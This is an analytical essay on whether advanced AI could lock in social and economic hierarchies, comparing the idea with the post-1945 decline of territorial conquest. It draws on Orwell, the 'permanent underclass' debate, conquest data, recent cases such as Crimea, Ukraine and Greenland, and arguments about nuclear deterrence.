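# Could advanced AI freeze social and political hierarchies the way deterrence froze borders?

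## The question and the terms it needs

Until the mid-twentieth century, strong states regularly took land from weaker ones. Since 1945 states have rarely taken large territories from one another by force, and the political map has changed mostly because empires withdrew and federations broke up. Political scientists offer several explanations. The best known is nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker fear nuclear retaliation. Others point to the legal ban on conquest, or to trade and industry, which made land less worth conquering.

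Some writers expect advanced AI to freeze power and wealth in a similar way. They think whoever is on top when the technology arrives will stay there, because the people below will have no way left to displace them. To judge the comparison, we need to know what has kept borders in place and whether anything similar would work on a hierarchy, meaning a lasting ranking of people, classes, rulers or states by power or wealth.

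Territorial conquest is taking another state's territory by force with the aim of keeping it, so a raid or a temporary occupation does not count. A frozen order is a distribution of territory, power or wealth that persists because fear deters challengers, because they try and fail, or because nobody tries any more. Persistence alone is not enough, since a family may stay the richest in town for thirty years by luck.

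### Orwell's version

The idea dates back to 1945. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, a column published in the London weekly Tribune on 19 October, ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell complained that people were neglecting the most urgent question about the atomic bomb, which was how hard it was to make.

Orwell thought the answer mattered because, through most of history and with some exceptions, despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, while ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and longbows, muskets and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which was fairly effective and could be made in almost any country. The breech-loading rifle that replaced it was more complex, but scores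 of countries could make it and smugglers could carry it, so Boers, Bulgars and Abyssinians could still fight for their independence, and sometimes win. He thought every advance after the rifle favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. He counted five states able to wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945.

The bomb seemed to continue this trend, since only three or four countries had the industry to build one. Orwell supposed that these countries would tacitly agree never to use it on each other and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. The great powers would then be safe from conquest by one another and from revolt by their subjects. He thought the result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity", and he could think of nothing that would upset it except slow changes in population. If the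 bomb had turned out as cheap as a bicycle, he thought it might have led to barbarism or to the end of the centralised police state.

Orwell made two predictions, one about war between states and one about revolt within them, and he argued much better for the first. Two states that can destroy each other's cities have an obvious reason to hesitate before invading each other. It is much less clear how an atomic bomb helps a government against a strike, a mutiny or a crowd in its own capital, and the column does not explain it. For the claim about revolt, Orwell relied on his general rule about costly weapons. Anyone who now argues that AI will freeze hierarchies has to supply the missing explanation, with a mechanism that works inside a society.

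Orwell soon had doubts. He had taken his map of three great empires from the American political theorist James Burnham, who predicted in 1941 that a new class of managers would replace the capitalists and run the world from a few superstates. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), published seven months after the Tribune column, Orwell wrote that an everlasting slave empire would either never come about or not last, because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society". One of his reasons was that rulers who don't have to listen to anyone make enormous mistakes, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting. He also noticed that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Burnham forecast German victory while Germany was winning, and Russian world conquest while the Red Army was advancing. The same criticism applies to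 Orwell's own column, which assumed that a trend in weaponry would continue indefinitely.

Orwell returned to the subject in his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), which contains long extracts from an imaginary treatise on how the ruling Party stays in power. The treatise lists four ways a ruling group can fall: a foreign power conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, it lets a strong and discontented middle group form beneath it, or it loses confidence in its own right to rule. A group that could guard against all four would rule for ever. In the novel, the military balance between the superstates removes only the danger of conquest, and the Party needs surveillance, propaganda and the secret police to guard against the other three. Though fictional, the list is a useful check on later theories, because nuclear weapons bear directly on only one of the four dangers, conquest.

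The collapse of the Soviet Union, one of the real superstates, fits this reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) observed that Orwell had no more idea than anyone else in 1945 of what would follow when such a state collapsed. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of working nuclear warheads, which had helped keep foreign armies out but did not hold the country together.

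### The present version

The current version of the idea replaces nuclear weapons with AI. In December 2024 Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that AI able to replace workers would entrench existing powers and weaken society's reasons to care about people. By 2026 the idea had become a catchphrase in San Francisco, the "permanent underclass". In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview by Rory Truex, the journalist Jasmine Sun explained it as class positions "frozen in time" once the rich can rent machines that work better and more cheaply than people.

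Sun called the phrase partly a meme and a hyperbole, and did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. But she found that the AI workers, founders and investors she knew widely expected AI, by default, to raise inequality and make it harder to move up. Evidence for this milder belief is not yet evidence for a freeze.

The phrase has also appeared in the Chinese business press, along with an objection. 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A frightening idea is going around Silicon Valley"), asks why the elite assumes that AI will hurt only ordinary people. 格隆 traces the power of today's elites to three sources: knowing things that others do not, charging for access to customers, and running organisations too large to copy. He argues that AI weakens all three, and gives as one example Chegg, an American homework-help company that has lost more than 99.5% of its peak market value.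 One company's collapse is weak evidence about a whole class, and others may have gained what Chegg lost. But the objection does show that "the hierarchy freezes" can mean several things. For example, it is unclear whether the phrase covers a case in which new owners push out the old ones and everybody else stays poor.

### Three things that could freeze

A hierarchy can be frozen in three senses: the same people stay at the top, the gaps between top and bottom stay the same size, or the rules by which positions change hands stay the same. Those rules may be laws of inheritance, elections, entrance examinations or the ordinary practice of hiring whoever does the job best. Writers on AI often switch between these senses without saying so.

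A wealth ranking can stay the same while the gap between rich and poor grows. Suppose one family owns ten times as much as another, and its wealth grows by 6% a year while the other's grows by 4%. After fifty years the ranking is unchanged, but the richer family owns about 26 times as much. In an essay on full automation, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel describe roughly this future, where inequality keeps growing without limit while the descendants of today's most patient AI investors remain on top.

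The Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the opposite case. Membership does not pass from parent to child; young people enter by an examination at sixteen, and the Party would recruit a whole new generation from the working class if it needed to. The structure stays the same as its members change, a kind of permanence that someone worried only about dynasties would miss. The novel's treatise compares the Party with the Catholic Church, which has outlived hereditary aristocracies by choosing its successors.

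Rules can also change in a way that fixes people in place afterwards. Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026) calculate in *The End Of Upward Mobility* that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth by all three of wages, income from property and total income. In Mexico the figure is below 1%, because the rich there mostly do not work for a wage, and well-paid doctors and lawyers do not own enough to join them. One way into the American upper class is therefore to earn a high salary and turn it into property. If AI did away with high salaries, that way in would close. Nobody's rank would change at first and no gap would widen, but people outside the upper class would have lost a way to enter it, and those inside would face fewer rivals.

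Social mobility, which is how far people's position can differ from that of their parents, disappears in such a case. Some persistence in family position is normal and can last for centuries. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used surnames to link people who lived in Florence in 1427 with probable descendants living there in 2011. They found a long-run earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that if one ancestor earned 10% more than another, the descendants today earn about 0.4% more on average. They found a stronger link for wealth in property, and some persistence in certain elite occupations. A faint trace of the old ranking survived even though Florence went from a republic to a duchy to a city in a modern state. In a fully frozen ranking, the earnings elasticity would be far closer to 1.

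Borders after 1945 are also a mixed case. Territory became hard to take by force, but wealth and influence kept moving between states. West Germany and Japan, both defeated and occupied in 1945, were among the world's largest economies within a few decades. So even if AI worked exactly as the bomb did, it would protect possessions from seizure without necessarily preserving anyone's rank.

### Deterrence, norms and leverage

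Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side fear the consequences. Nuclear deterrence depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This is one reason nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. A state without this capability has a weaker threat, because an enemy might hope to destroy its whole arsenal in one strike.

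A norm is a shared rule that people mostly keep because they think it is right, or because they expect others to condemn or punish those who break it. The territorial integrity norm forbids changing borders by force or the threat of force. Deterrence and norms can both keep borders fixed, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible. If the threat weakens, a deterred state may take the land it still wants, while a state that has accepted the norm may not be looking for a chance to do so. That state may start looking, though, if it sees others break the rule and gain from it.

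Within a society, the closest equivalent to a retaliatory force is leverage, meaning what people can withhold from those above them, such as labour, taxes, military service or obedience. Workers use leverage in a general strike, and soldiers use it when they refuse to fire on a crowd. Two nuclear powers deter each other because each can hurt the other, but in the AI scenario only one side keeps that power. This is closer to Orwell's picture of a bomb held over people who cannot retaliate than to the standoff between Washington and Moscow.

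How much leverage people would lose depends on the kind of AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Labour-replacing AI is a stronger condition, in which AI and robots do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. *The Intelligence Curse*, the essay series that grew out of Laine's argument, describes it as human work having almost no market value for the great majority of tasks that people now do for wages. AGI could exist for years without meeting this condition if running it cost more than paying a person or if robots stayed clumsy. Inequality could rise sharply even if AI replaced much less labour. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that even if many well-paid jobs survive, the share of income that goes to owners instead of workers may increase greatly.

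Lock-in is the strongest of these terms, and means a state of affairs so stable that one expects it to last for centuries or far longer. The borders of 1945 have lasted about eighty years, so even if they are a frozen order, they are far from showing that lock-in is possible.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Some of these assumptions already hold in part. The strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of those companies' research, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Sun said in the interview with Truex that success in programming may carry over poorly to other jobs because programming has plentiful training material, all the necessary information is inside the computer, and people can see whether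 the program runs. People can also check answers in mathematics, so AI's results there don't show whether she is right. AI has not yet taken over nearly all paid work, least of all physical work, and governments still need people to staff their armies, police forces and offices.

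## How much territorial conquest declined after 1945

Since 1945, the conquest of whole states has almost ended, but the seizure of small pieces of land has continued. Writers disagree about whether conquest disappeared or never stopped, often because they are counting different things.

### Whole states

In *State Death* (2007), the American political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, roughly a third of the 200 or so states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 died, about three-quarters of them violently. Until 1945 a state died about once every three years on average, though the deaths came in bursts. Eight states died between 1936 and 1940, when Italy annexed Ethiopia and took over Albania, Germany absorbed Austria and dismembered Czechoslovakia, Germany and the Soviet Union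 divided Poland, and the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

In the eight decades since 1945, the main attempts to take over a whole state fit in a short table.

| Year | Attacker and target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | North Korea, South Korea | Failed; the fighting stopped in 1953 near the old dividing line |
| 1950 | China, Tibet | Succeeded |
| 1975 | North Vietnam, South Vietnam | Succeeded |
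| 1975 | Indonesia, East Timor | Indonesia withdrew in 1999; independent since 2002 |
| 1990 | Iraq, Kuwait | A US-led coalition drove Iraq out in 1991 |
| 2022 | Russia, Ukraine | Russia failed to take the country and still occupies part of it |

Only two of these conquests have lasted, those of Tibet and South Vietnam. A study summary from the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli research institute, lists the same two as the post-war conquests of entire nations. Both are open to dispute. Few governments had ever recognised Tibet as independent, and both Vietnamese governments claimed to be the rightful rulers of a single country. Someone who regards Tibet as part of China and the Vietnam War as a civil war would count none.

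The table leaves out cases where a strong state replaced a weaker one's government without annexing any territory, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1979. Both countries survived as states, but their rulers depended on foreign troops for years. Strong states could therefore still dominate weak ones after conquest had nearly ended, but they no longer abolished them in the process.

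### Parts of states

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, reported in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to conquer parts of states had remained far more common than earlier studies recognised. Those studies had concluded that conquest fell sharply after 1945 and practically stopped after 1975, but Altman compiled a fuller list of attempts. His book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That is an average of between one and two attempts a year, including failures.

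After 1945, the method of conquest changed more than its frequency. Before then, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Altman calls this strategy the fait accompli, which means seizing something suddenly and betting that the other side will not fight to get it back. States using it have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which lowers the risk of war. China's capture of the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 is an example, though the two navies did fight.

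Such places are often worth little. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that neither the resources of a disputed area nor the ethnicity of its people explains most seizures since 1945. In their view, people more often seize land to be seen seizing it, and many attempts begin with officers who hope to advance their careers. If that is right, making land less valuable would not stop small seizures.

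Forcible border changes between independent states also became rarer after the Second World War, according to another series that covers 1816 to 2025 and includes conquest, annexation, occupation and transfers made under threat. Before 1945 these changes clustered around the major wars, partly because one aggressor's success created openings for others. Hungary, for example, regained lost land from its neighbours with German help. Later changes more often involved islands and other outlying places, or land whose ownership was already unclear.

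### How the measure changes the answer

Counting attempted conquests gives a higher figure than counting only lasting gains. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 but lost them within eleven weeks, so the seizure counts only as an attempt. If attempts stay common while successes become rare, borders would still be frozen in the sense that they have become harder to move, even though states keep trying.

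Measuring conquest by area gives different results again, because a single large war can outweigh decades of small seizures. Russia occupies roughly a fifth of Ukraine, an area larger than Portugal, so by this measure the years since 2022 would look like a sharp reversal of the decline. A count of attempts would give the invasion of Ukraine the same weight as the capture of an uninhabited reef.

The number of borders has also grown, and more than 300 pairs of states now adjoin each other. As a result, the decline in forcible border changes since 1945 looks steeper per pair of neighbours than in raw numbers. For example, if states seize a neighbour's land once a year while the number of pairs rises from 100 to 300, the yearly risk for an average pair falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 300. But the rate per pair can overstate how much more restrained governments have become, because it also falls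 when a peaceful federation splits into several peaceful neighbours.

The size of the measured decline also depends on when the data start and which states they cover. Altman's data begin in 1918, so his earlier period is short and includes the Second World War, when conquest was most frequent. A series that starts in 1816 also includes quieter decades, but if it covers only independent states, it omits most of the African and Asian kingdoms that European empires took over in the nineteenth century. Including them would make the earlier period look more violent and the later decline larger.

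By all these measures, large conquests became much rarer after 1945, but the evidence does not show that states stopped taking land. Altman concludes that states have mainly been avoiding war rather than territorial gain, which is evidence against the legal ban on conquest being the main reason for the decline.

### Crimea and the Falklands

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 shows how a fait accompli works. On 22 February, after months of protest in Kyiv, the Ukrainian parliament removed President Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled the city. Five days later, armed men without insignia occupied the regional parliament and government buildings in Simferopol, the Crimean capital. While the gunmen were inside, deputies installed a pro-Russian prime minister and called a referendum.

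Over the following days Russian troops, some of them from Russia's leased naval base at Sevastopol, took over airports and roads and surrounded Ukrainian bases, but mostly waited outside them. Moscow denied that the men were Russian soldiers, which gave other governments a reason to hesitate. Ukraine's new leaders, only days in office, chose to hold back and lose the peninsula rather than order their troops to open fire and risk a full invasion.

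The organisers held the referendum on 16 March, under occupation, and announced an overwhelming vote for joining Russia. President Vladimir Putin signed the treaty of annexation two days later. On 24 March Ukraine ordered its remaining forces to leave. The operation had taken less than four weeks and killed very few people. Western governments imposed sanctions, but no country sent an army to take Crimea back.

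Russia seized Crimea with little shooting, which shifted the decision about whether to start a war to Ukraine. To take the peninsula back, Ukraine would have had to attack a stronger opponent that was already in place. Crimea was a bolder target than most in Altman's data because it had more than two million inhabitants and thousands of Ukrainian troops.

Argentina's seizure of the Falklands was closer to the usual pattern, but Argentina misjudged Britain's response. Its forces landed on 2 April 1982 and quickly overpowered a few dozen British marines on islands with about 1,800 inhabitants. Its military government expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain sent a fleet instead, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, after about 900 people had died. According to the Dickey Center's notice, Altman found that miscalculations of this kind started many of the wars since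 1945.

### A map that changed without conquest

The political map changed a great deal in these decades. In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies and other dependent territories. Most of those territories are now independent states. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding in 1945, 99 at the end of 1960, 159 at the end of 1990 and 193 after South Sudan joined in 2011. Most of the increase came from new states, though some came from defeated powers and neutral countries that joined late.

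The largest wave of new states came from the end of the European empires. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone. Another wave followed the end of communist rule in Europe, when the Soviet Union split into fifteen states in 1991 and Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia also broke up.

Much of the decolonization and breakup of states after 1945 was violent. France fought for nearly eight years to keep Algeria, and the Yugoslav wars killed well over 100,000 people. But most of the fighting was between rulers and the people they ruled, or between groups competing for the remains of a common state, so statistics on conquest between states mostly exclude it. In a few cases, a neighbouring state took colonial land. India seized Goa in 1961 from Portugal, which had refused to give it up, and Morocco moved into Western Sahara in 1975 as Spain withdrew.

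The new states mostly kept the borders they inherited. African governments agreed in 1964 to respect the colonial borders, and the Soviet republics became independent within the boundaries Moscow had drawn for them. In many places, then, completely different people came to govern within the same borders.

The collapse of the colonial empires may matter more for the comparison with AI than any count of conquests. These empires were hierarchies, with a ruling country above subject peoples, and they collapsed during the decades in which conquest was becoming rare. France tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in 1960 but still gave up Algeria two years later, just as the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite its nuclear arsenal.

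### The war in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and sent troops towards Kyiv. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the invasion as an outlier among recent violations of the ban on conquest, because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. The invasion also lacked the usual features of a fait accompli, since the target was large, populous and defended, and nobody could have expected to take it without a war.

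Russia's attempt to take the whole country failed within weeks, and the war became a fight over parts of it. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv by early April 2022, and that autumn Ukraine recovered most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson. In September Russia announced that it was annexing four Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. A Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2023 did not break through, and since then Russia has gained ground slowly and with heavy losses.

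The main territorial dispute in the peace talks is over the Donbas, the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of eastern Ukraine. In October 2026, Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) relayed a report by The Economist, based on Ukrainian officials, outlining a new American plan. The Donbas would become a demilitarised zone, and Ukraine would drop its bid to join NATO in return for investment and EU membership. Russia would get some relief from sanctions.

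Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Russia still demanded the rest of the Donetsk region, which Ukraine refuses to hand over (Zoria, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had claimed to control land in the Donbas that Ukraine held, and that the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's account (Vivdych, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*, 2026). The negotiators did agree on a large prisoner exchange.

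A few days later Zelensky said that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in exchange for NATO membership. The October plan had reportedly offered the reverse on NATO. YAC News' *U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says* (2026) added that U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had privately called membership unrealistic.

As of 5 December, Russia was still attacking Kyiv daily, and the parties had set no date for another round of talks. Fenbert reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) that European, Ukrainian and American officials had met online on 4 December to agree on a common position. Britain and France accused Russia of stalling.

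The terms of any settlement will affect how researchers classify the war. If Ukraine gave up the part of Donetsk that it still holds, Russia would have used threats to gain land that its army had failed to capture, and the transfer would count in any data series that includes coerced transfers. A demilitarised zone that legally remained Ukrainian would be harder to classify. If the fighting stopped along the front line, Russia would still hold more land than any other state has taken from a neighbour in Europe since 1945. One war does not reverse an eighty-year decline, but it shows that a large state can still attempt a large conquest and keep part of what it takes.

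### Greenland

The United States has also claimed an ally's territory. President Donald Trump has said since 2019 that he wants to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. In his second term he threatened to take it over and refused to rule out military force. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland 2026) recounts that early in 2026 he threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the island came under American control. Denmark was willing to discuss a larger American military presence but not a transfer of sovereignty.

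On 22 September 2026 Trump and the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that leaves the island under Danish control. It allows the United States to expand its base at Pituffik in the north-west and set up further defence areas. According to Grieshaber (2026), in *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, the text reaffirms the territorial integrity of the Danish kingdom and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It also bars non-NATO countries from setting up military installations there.

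Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026) reports that the Danish parliament followed on 19 November by 109 votes to none, leaving only a formal diplomatic note to Washington before the agreement could take effect.

The Greenland dispute does not count as a conquest, because no territory changed hands. Trump obtained wider military access after months of threats, though the 1951 defence agreement had already given the United States broad freedom to expand its bases. He may still pursue the claim. When reporters asked him at the signing of the US-Denmark-Greenland agreement whether an American acquisition of Greenland was off the table, he did not respond (Amiri and Keaten, 2026, *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security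 after prolonged tensions*).

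## Nuclear deterrence as an explanation

Nuclear weapons and the decline of large conquests both date from 1945, so the weapons may have caused the decline. The case is strongest for the great powers, which repeatedly invaded one another before 1945. Since then, no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war. It is much less clear that nuclear weapons protected borders in South America or West Africa.

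### How deterrence could protect a border

A state that invades a nuclear-armed neighbour to take a province could defeat the neighbour's army and still lose its own cities if the neighbour has a second-strike capability. When both sides have this capability, neither can win an all-out war. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023), a review of recent books on the subject, treats this as the root of the "theory of the nuclear revolution". Supporters of the full theory expect nuclear-armed states to avoid war with each other and to lose interest in arms races, allies and strategic territory.

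The threat is still hard to believe, because a government that used nuclear weapons to save one province would invite the destruction of its whole country. The American economist Thomas Schelling answered that the government need not threaten a deliberate strike, because any fighting creates some chance of a nuclear war that neither side intends. A radar operator may misread a signal, an officer may act without orders, or an air raid may hit missile bases by accident and convince the defender that it is about to lose its whole arsenal. Avey points out that deterrence depends on this danger, because leaders with perfect control over events could fight limited wars safely.

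A nuclear state can also extend its protection to allies, but a threat to use nuclear weapons on another country's behalf is even harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris. The United States stationed troops in West Germany so that an invasion would kill Americans from the first day, and it built far more nuclear weapons than it needed to protect itself. Ukraine never had such a guarantee. In the 1990s it gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances that did not commit anyone to fight for it. Russia has since invaded Ukraine but no member of NATO. This fits the theory of nuclear deterrence, although NATO's conventional forces may also have discouraged an attack.

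Governments usually run greater risks to keep land than to gain it, so nuclear danger should favour whoever already holds it. But an attacker that seizes land quickly can gain this advantage, so the weapons that discourage a seizure can also protect its results. Once Russia held Crimea, anyone who wanted to restore the old border had to attack a nuclear power.

### A simple condition for attack

The argument fits into one condition. An attack is worth making if

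pV − C − qD > 0

Here V is the value of the land to the attacker, p is the chance of winning it, and C is the cost of conventional fighting. The chance that the war turns nuclear is q, and D is the damage the attacker would then suffer. A secure ability to retaliate keeps D high. The risk of escalation keeps q above zero, and a guarantee from a nuclear ally does the same for states without nuclear weapons.

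Suppose the land is worth 10, the chance of winning is 0.8 and the attacker's losses from fighting are 4. Without nuclear weapons the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4, so the attack is worthwhile. If the attacker loses a further 1,000 in a nuclear war, a hundred times the value of the land, the expected gain falls to zero once q, the chance that the war turns nuclear, reaches 4/1,000, or 0.4%. Even an attacker who is 99.6% sure that the war would stay conventional then has no reason to start it.

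Suppose instead that the attacker tries to seize a small piece of land worth 1, with the same chance of winning and losses from fighting of 0.1. The expected gain before any nuclear risk is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the seizure is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. At a risk of 0.1%, the large attack would still have an expected gain of 3, while the small one would have an expected loss of 0.3. Small seizures from a nuclear state therefore make sense only if the attacker can keep the risk very low, for instance by choosing an empty island that nobody would start a nuclear war over.

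Nuclear deterrence could help explain why, in Altman's data, small seizures persisted while large conquests declined. It can't be the whole explanation, because many of those seizures involved no nuclear state.

The numbers are invented, and no leader knows the true value of q. The condition also assumes that leaving things as they are has a value of zero, but a government that expects disaster if it waits may attack even when the sum is negative. Factors other than nuclear risk can also make an attack unprofitable. If the losses from conventional fighting in the first example were 9 instead of 4, the attack would have a net value of -1 even without nuclear weapons.

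### Whether the bomb was necessary

The American political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the Cold War would probably have stayed cold without the bomb, because conventional war was already destructive enough by 1945 to deter both sides. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people. The only two countries able to start another such war, the United States and the Soviet Union, had both won the last one and were fairly content with what they held. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over invasion. Both governments also believed that a small war between them could easily grow into an intolerable one, and the Korean War reinforced this belief.

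Mueller thought that even a successful Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have left the United States free to mobilise as it had after 1941. Stalin knew how much American industry could produce, since it had sent him 409,526 trucks, among other supplies. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and a major conventional war to a jump from the fifth. The first is more frightening, but people who are reasonably happy with life avoid both.

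Mueller also pointed to peace that nuclear weapons could not easily explain. The United States could have invaded Canada without fearing retaliation, yet nobody expected it to. (Donald Trump has since spoken of making Canada the fifty-first state, but through economic pressure.) The 48 richest countries had not fought each other since 1945, with minor exceptions such as the Falklands War and the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Spain and Italy, for example, were at peace even though neither had nuclear weapons.

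Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of the nuclear revolution, replied in the same issue with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), arguing that conventional weapons could not reproduce three features of nuclear war. The first was the scale of destruction. Even in defeat in 1945, most Germans and Japanese survived, and many went on to prosper. The second was that nuclear war would ruin both sides, whereas a conventional war can leave a winner who thinks it was worth fighting. The third was that nuclear war could destroy a country within hours, before its leaders had time to negotiate.

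Jervis added that conventional wars are sometimes short, with light losses for the winner, as Germany's were in 1939 and 1940 and Israel's was in 1967. An ambitious leader can therefore hope for a low C, but hardly for a low D.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports Jervis on this point. Few countries commemorate the Second World War as intensely as Russia, yet its government started a large war that it apparently expected to win quickly. Memories of past destruction do not deter a leader who thinks the next war will be different. Mueller's argument about contentment is harder to answer, because fear of retaliation cannot explain why a strong state leaves a defenceless neighbour alone.

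More recent critics accept that nuclear weapons matter but reject much of the theory about them. Avey reviews four books, by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They observe that nuclear powers kept competing for allies and military advantage long after the theory gave them reason to stop. Lieber and Press also argue that better sensors, accuracy and AI are making retaliatory forces vulnerable again.

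All of these critics nevertheless accept that major war between nuclear states has become less likely. Gavin even says the theory correctly predicted that great powers would largely stop fighting wars of conquest. Avey thinks the critics' own evidence should make them less confident than this. If the theory was wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, other causes might partly explain why it was right about war.

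*The myth of the nuclear revolution* (Craig and Amadae, 2021), a review of Lieber and Press's book, defends the theory by distinguishing military planners from political leaders. American planners prepared throughout the Cold War to win a nuclear war. But in the crises over Berlin and Cuba, when war looked possible, American leaders made major concessions despite their country's huge nuclear superiority. Their caution is good evidence that nuclear danger influenced their decisions, though it does not show that they would have gone to war without that danger.

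### What the statistics can show

To test whether states with nuclear weapons fight each other less, researchers have treated each pair of states in each year as one observation. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) used pairs from the whole international system and separated wars from minor disputes. It found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did.

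Taken literally, results of this kind implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, attributed this figure to a methodological error. If a group of pairs of states has had no wars, an ordinary regression cannot produce a finite estimate, and the software may report an enormous number that reflects only the absence of wars so far. Using methods they considered more suitable and controlling for earlier conflict, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in either war or minor clashes.

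Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had the bomb. They thought nuclear weapons had emboldened their owners to widen their ambitions. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and objected to treating all pairs as alike. When he allowed for the differences between pairs, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but he found a robust deterrent effect, with other states less likely to target nuclear-armed ones in military disputes. This is the statistical result most favourable to the idea that the bomb protects its owner's territory, but a military dispute can be a mere threat, and most disputes are not attempts at conquest.

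The researchers disagree partly because they have so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, counted 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with 1,115 yearly observations, and 13,813 pairs without nuclear weapons, with more than half a million. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, and some of these, such as Britain and France, were close allies. The larger group is also a poor comparison, since it includes pairs like Tanzania and Turkey that had no reason to fight and no means of reaching each other.

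A rough calculation shows that the record is too short to prove much. Suppose nuclear weapons had no effect, and pairs of this kind fought a war on average once in every 1,000 yearly observations. The expected number of wars in the nuclear record would be about 1.1, with a 33% chance of none and a 37% chance of exactly one. If nuclear weapons halved the risk, the chance of exactly one would be 32%. A single war, such as the one India and Pakistan fought in 1999, would therefore be almost equally likely in either case.

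Bell and Miller's result is therefore consistent with nuclear weapons having either a useful effect or none. In addition, states with dangerous enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so a pair of nuclear states may fight more than an average pair and still fight less than it would have without them.

### The stability-instability paradox

Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they may encourage small ones, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that two states confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight below that level. In the condition for attack, q falls almost to zero for a limited war, so states weigh gains against losses as they would without nuclear weapons. Jervis doubted this because an attacker can never be sure that a limited war will stay limited.

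Robert Powell, an American theorist of nuclear crises, later made a similar prediction for a different reason. In his model, the danger of escalation restrains the stronger side. India, for example, could normally answer a Pakistani incursion with its much larger army, but it may hold back if doing so might lead to nuclear war. Pakistan can then risk a small attack that it would otherwise avoid. This reverses Snyder's reasoning, in which small wars happen because nuclear war seems remote rather than close.

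The Kargil war is the standard example. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain peaks on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India won back most of the peaks by late July, after fighting that killed more than 1,000 people. Indian forces had crossed into Pakistani territory in the wars of 1965 and 1971, but this time India's cabinet forbade its troops and aircraft to cross the line, even in the first weeks, when their operations were failing.

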